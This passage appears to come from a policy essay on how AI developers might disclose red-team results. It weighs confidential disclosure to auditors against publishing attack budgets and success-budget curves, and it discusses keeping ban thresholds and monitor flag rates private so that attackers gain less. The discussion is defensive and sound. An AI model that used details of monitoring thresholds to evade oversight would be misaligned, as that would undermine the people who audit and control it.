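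Confidential disclosure is enough for a regulator who has to approve or restrict one model, but it doesn't help a company choosing between two models or a researcher tracking whether attacks are coming to need fewer queries. It also leaves the public dependent on the auditor's competence, whereas wider publication would let more experts find mistakes in the method.

A developer could combine the two kinds of disclosure by publishing the unit of attempt, the budget, the number of goals and the success-budget curve, and giving auditors the attack texts, the ban threshold and the rate at which monitors flagged the red team. The auditor could then state publicly whether the tested budget covers one account, five accounts or fifty, without revealing the threshold. If attackers could cause a harm with a few answers, even a rough curve might be too informative to publish, and the developer could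 publish only the budget and the auditor's verdict.
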